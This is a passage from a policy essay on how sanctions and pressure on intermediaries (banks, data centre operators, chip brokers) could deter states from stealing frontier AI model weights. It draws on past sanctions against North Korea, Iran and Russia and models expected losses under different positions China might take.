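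The bank's managers must weigh one client against the whole dollar business. If the client brings in $5 million a year and the dollar business $200 million, dropping the client makes sense once keeping it creates more than a 2.5 per cent yearly chance of losing the dollar business. Many banks also turn away lawful customers from the same country, because checking each customer costs more than that customer brings in.

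The United States may need to do little to make banks cut off a sanctioned state, as the case of Banco Delta Asia shows. This Macau bank held about $25 million for North Korean clients. In September 2005, the US Treasury proposed barring American banks from dealing with it. Within days, depositors withdrew about a third of the bank's deposits, and the Macau authorities took control. The Treasury did not make the ban final until March 2007. By then the US government wanted North Korea to have its money back, but commercial banks, including the Bank of China, would not handle it. The US Federal Reserve eventually sent the money through Russia's central bank to a small Russian bank. Reassuring banks was harder than scaring them, which is a problem for members that want to offer sanctions relief.

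By 2013 Treasury officials had warned more than 145 banks in over 60 countries about the 2010 American law on dealings with blacklisted Iranian banks. They cut off only two from the American financial system, China's Bank of Kunlun and Iraq's Elaf Islamic Bank. Elaf reduced its Iranian business and regained access within a year. Most other banks had stopped doing business with Iran without being punished, so counting penalties would badly understate what the law achieved.

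In December 2023 President Joe Biden extended the threat of sanctions to foreign banks that handle significant transactions for Russia's war industry, even unknowingly. This quickly reduced exports to Russia. Turkey's fell by about a third in early 2024, and China's were nearly 16 per cent lower in March than a year before. But China's exports recovered, and over all of 2024 they were 4 per cent higher than in 2023. The Treasury does not seem to have sanctioned a foreign bank under the new powers until January 2025, when it named Keremet Bank in Kyrgyzstan.

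### How trade gets around the banks

Much of the recovery came from small banks. A bank that earns $20 million a year from Russian clients and $2 million from dollar payments gains by keeping those clients even if it is certain to lose its dollar account. Bank of Kunlun was in a similar position, and it remained China's main channel for payments to Iran after the United States cut it off. Marginal deterrence is therefore a problem with intermediaries as well as states, because once a bank has lost access to dollars, the United States has little left to threaten it with. The bank can then specialise in clients that other banks refuse.

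Traders can also avoid sending money across borders. In October 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* described an arrangement in which a Chinese buyer of Iranian oil paid a little-known Chinese finance company, which then paid Chinese contractors working in Iran. Up to $8.4 billion moved this way in 2024. Iran received roads and power plants instead of cash, and no New York bank was involved.

Cryptocurrency offers another way around sanctions. Chainalysis counted more than $51 billion in transfers of A7A5, a digital coin tied to the rouble, during about the first six months of its existence. The same coins changed hands many times, so the trade they paid for was much smaller. The United States sanctioned the coin's issuer in August 2025.

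Iran still seems to use ordinary banks a good deal. In November 2026 the US Treasury identified nearly $15 billion of transactions over 20 months that may be connected to Iran's "shadow banking" networks of exchange houses and front companies (Shalal, *US imposes sanctions on dozens linked to Iran's shadow banking networks*, 2026). The Treasury sanctioned more than two dozen companies and people, and warned that anyone who helps Iran evade sanctions could lose access to the American financial system (Xinhua, *U.S. imposes sanctions on shadow banking networks linked to Iran*, 2026).

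As of late August, Washington had not carried out that threat against a major Chinese bank. With a visit by Xi weeks away, the administration had spared the large Chinese banks and companies that depend on the American financial system, according to ABC News' *Trump's new economic squeeze on Iran has a big challenge* (2026). Raufoglu's *What If China Doesn't Play Ball?* reports that sanctions specialists thought the campaign against Iran could work only if Washington acted on its threats.

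Global Times' *China opposes US secondary sanctions under new Russia-Iran law* (2026) reports that a law signed in September also allows the president to impose tariffs of up to 100 per cent on countries that import Russian oil or gas. China could not escape such a tariff by moving the trade to a small bank. But the tariff would raise prices for Americans and invite retaliation, so the president has the same reasons to hesitate.

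China's commerce ministry can also forbid Chinese companies to obey a foreign sanctions law that it considers unjustified, under rules from January 2021. If a bank drops a Chinese client in breach of such an order, the client can sue for damages. The ministry announced no such order in the first four years, and a bank can usually give some other reason for closing an account. Such rules also seem to do little when companies risk losing access to the American market. In 2018 the European Union extended a similar law from 1996 to cover the renewed US sanctions on Iran, but large firms such as the oil company Total left Iran anyway.

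### Who could be penalised over a stolen model

A state with stolen weights would need some of the same intermediaries, along with people who can supply chips. The table shows what each could lose.

| Intermediary | What it does for the thief | What it stands to lose | Why it might help anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre operator | Rents out chips | New American chips, other customers | It may not know what the customer is running |
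| Chip broker | Buys chips and ships them on | A front company, sometimes its owner's liberty | It can set up a new company within weeks |
| Bank | Handles the payments | Its dollar accounts | The sums are small, or it has little dollar business |
| Cryptocurrency launderer | Turns stolen coins into cash | Coins that companies freeze | It takes a large share of the money |
| Blacklisted chipmaker | Supplies its own chips | Little that it has not already lost | Its government may ask it to |

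Data centre operators are probably the easiest to deter. Renting four B300 chips to a thief brings in about $250,000 a year, while an operator with 1,000 of them takes in about $63 million a year. If the penalty cost the operator a year's revenue, renting to the thief would not be worth the risk once the chance of punishment exceeded 0.4 per cent.

But the operator can weigh that risk only if it suspects something. The thief can rent through a front company and encrypt the file. Members could require operators to check who their customers are, and punish those that don't. Operators might then turn away everyone from suspect countries, as banks have done, which would hurt many people who had no part in the theft.

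The sanctions on MiraclePlus suggest that the United States might also punish those who finance stolen weights. Once the Treasury has blacklisted a thief, it can fine companies that unknowingly break the sanctions, according to Xinhua's report on the Iranian networks. This gives American chip suppliers a reason to check where their products end up.

Banks are less likely to notice a small operation. A payment of $1.25 million for forty H100s looks like any other electronics order, and North Korea could pay in stolen cryptocurrency. The chips alone for a data centre with 10,000 H100s would cost more than $300 million, and the project would involve several banks, a builder and a power company. Threats to intermediaries therefore work best against the large projects that a chip embargo already makes difficult.

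### How China's position changes the sum

For a state considering stealing a model, the chance of punishment, q, and the loss that punishment would bring, L, both depend heavily on what China does. The table gives three situations. It assumes that the model is worth $2 billion to North Korea or Iran and $20 billion to China, which has far more chips to run it on. All the values and probabilities are invented.

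| China's position | Possible thief | q | L | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member that shares evidence and enforces | North Korea | 32% | $6.4 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Member that shares evidence and enforces | Iran, if it can export oil | 32% | $63 billion | $20 billion |
| Outsider that shelters the thief | North Korea | 14% | $0.1 billion | $0.02 billion |
| The accused | China | 0.4% | $500 billion | $2 billion |

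If China is a member, it can raise q as well as L. Much of North Korea's internet traffic passes through Chinese networks, and most of its imports cross the Chinese border, so China might notice a theft or a shipment of chips that others would miss. In the table, China's membership is assumed to raise the chances of detection and of attribution to 80 per cent each, while the chance that members then act stays at 50 per cent. Multiplying the three gives a q of 32 per cent, just enough to deter North Korea. If China used its influence to protect its neighbour, and the chance that members act fell to 25 per cent, q would fall to 16 per cent, too low to deter North Korea.

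Iran would have far more to lose, an estimated $63 billion. This estimate assumes that China stops buying Iran's oil for ten years and that a third of the income is a real loss, and it discounts later losses, as the North Korean estimate does. On these assumptions, even a 4 per cent chance of punishment would deter the theft of a $2 billion model. Although the United States has few new penalties for Iran, a coalition that included China would have a very large one. That threat would be much weaker during a blockade, when Iran would lose only possible later sales if China refused to buy. A government at war might also value the model at far more than $2 billion.

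If China stays outside and shelters the thief, members lose nearly all the trade they could have cut. They would also find it harder to discover the theft, especially if the model ran in a Chinese data centre. The table therefore lowers the chance of detection to 40 per cent and leaves the other two chances unchanged. Threats against Chinese banks could recover some of the lost pressure. But if they permanently cut China's trade with North Korea by 15 per cent, about as much as its exports to Russia fell in March 2024, L would still be only about $1 billion, half of what the model is worth. China could also give the thief chips, which would make the model worth more.

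China would lose heavily if members sanctioned it for stealing a model, but the threat is hard to believe because they would suffer badly too. Washington has already held back much milder penalties to avoid Chinese retaliation. The table assumes a 42 per cent chance that members detect and trace the theft, and a 1 per cent chance that they then break off most trade with China, which would cost it $500 billion. The chance that they act would have to be nearly 10 per cent to deter the theft.

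The United States continues to impose small penalties. In October it told its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). In November it sanctioned two Chinese companies over dealings with Cuba, reportedly for the first time, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct wrongful practices over sanctions on Chinese firms* (2026). Beijing objected to both measures. Both impose far smaller losses than would be needed to deter the theft of a frontier model.

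If China had joined an agreement, it would have another reason not to steal models. Under the MIRI draft, it could veto a collective penalty, but it could not stop the United States from leaving and resuming the development that the agreement had halted. If Chinese leaders had joined because they feared superintelligence, they might mind a US withdrawal more than sanctions.

### Whether the United States and China could bring in everyone else

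In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues think a coalition that included the two countries "would likely be able to attract nearly all other states", partly by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, with economic sanctions where those incentives were not enough. They believe that if the coalition was worried enough about superintelligence, it could bring other potential AI developers into the agreement or suppress their work enough that it posed no threat.

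There are good reasons for this view. The United States and China control most of the computing power behind frontier AI. China also has a hold over North Korea and Iran, and its trade with Russia exceeds $200 billion a year. Few governments could risk defying both Washington and Beijing.

North Korea, however, did defy China and Russia, and both voted for the sanctions against it in 2016 and 2017. The pressure may have helped persuade Kim Jong Un to negotiate, but he kept his nuclear weapons. China has never pushed North Korea to the point of collapse, which could send refugees into China and leave an American ally on its border.

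Recent diplomacy over Iran suggests a similar limit. Edgard Kagan, a former US ambassador to Malaysia, expects Beijing to do as little as it can without openly confronting Washington, according to ABC News. Sun Yun of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, thinks China would cooperate with pressure for specific concessions but not with an attempt to bring down the Iranian government. Members would therefore be more likely to get Chinese help by demanding something limited, such as data centre inspections, than by trying to ruin the thief's economy.

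Scher and colleagues' claim is also about a coalition that is very concerned about superintelligence. China might cut off North Korea to stop a project that it thought could kill everyone, but it might do much less about a stolen model that North Korea used to rob cryptocurrency exchanges in other countries.

The claim is also about suppressing AI development, not the use of a finished model. Even without Chinese help, Russia could supply the few dozen chips needed to run one. China could threaten Russia's trade to prevent this, but it would first have to detect the shipment, which would fit in a single truck.
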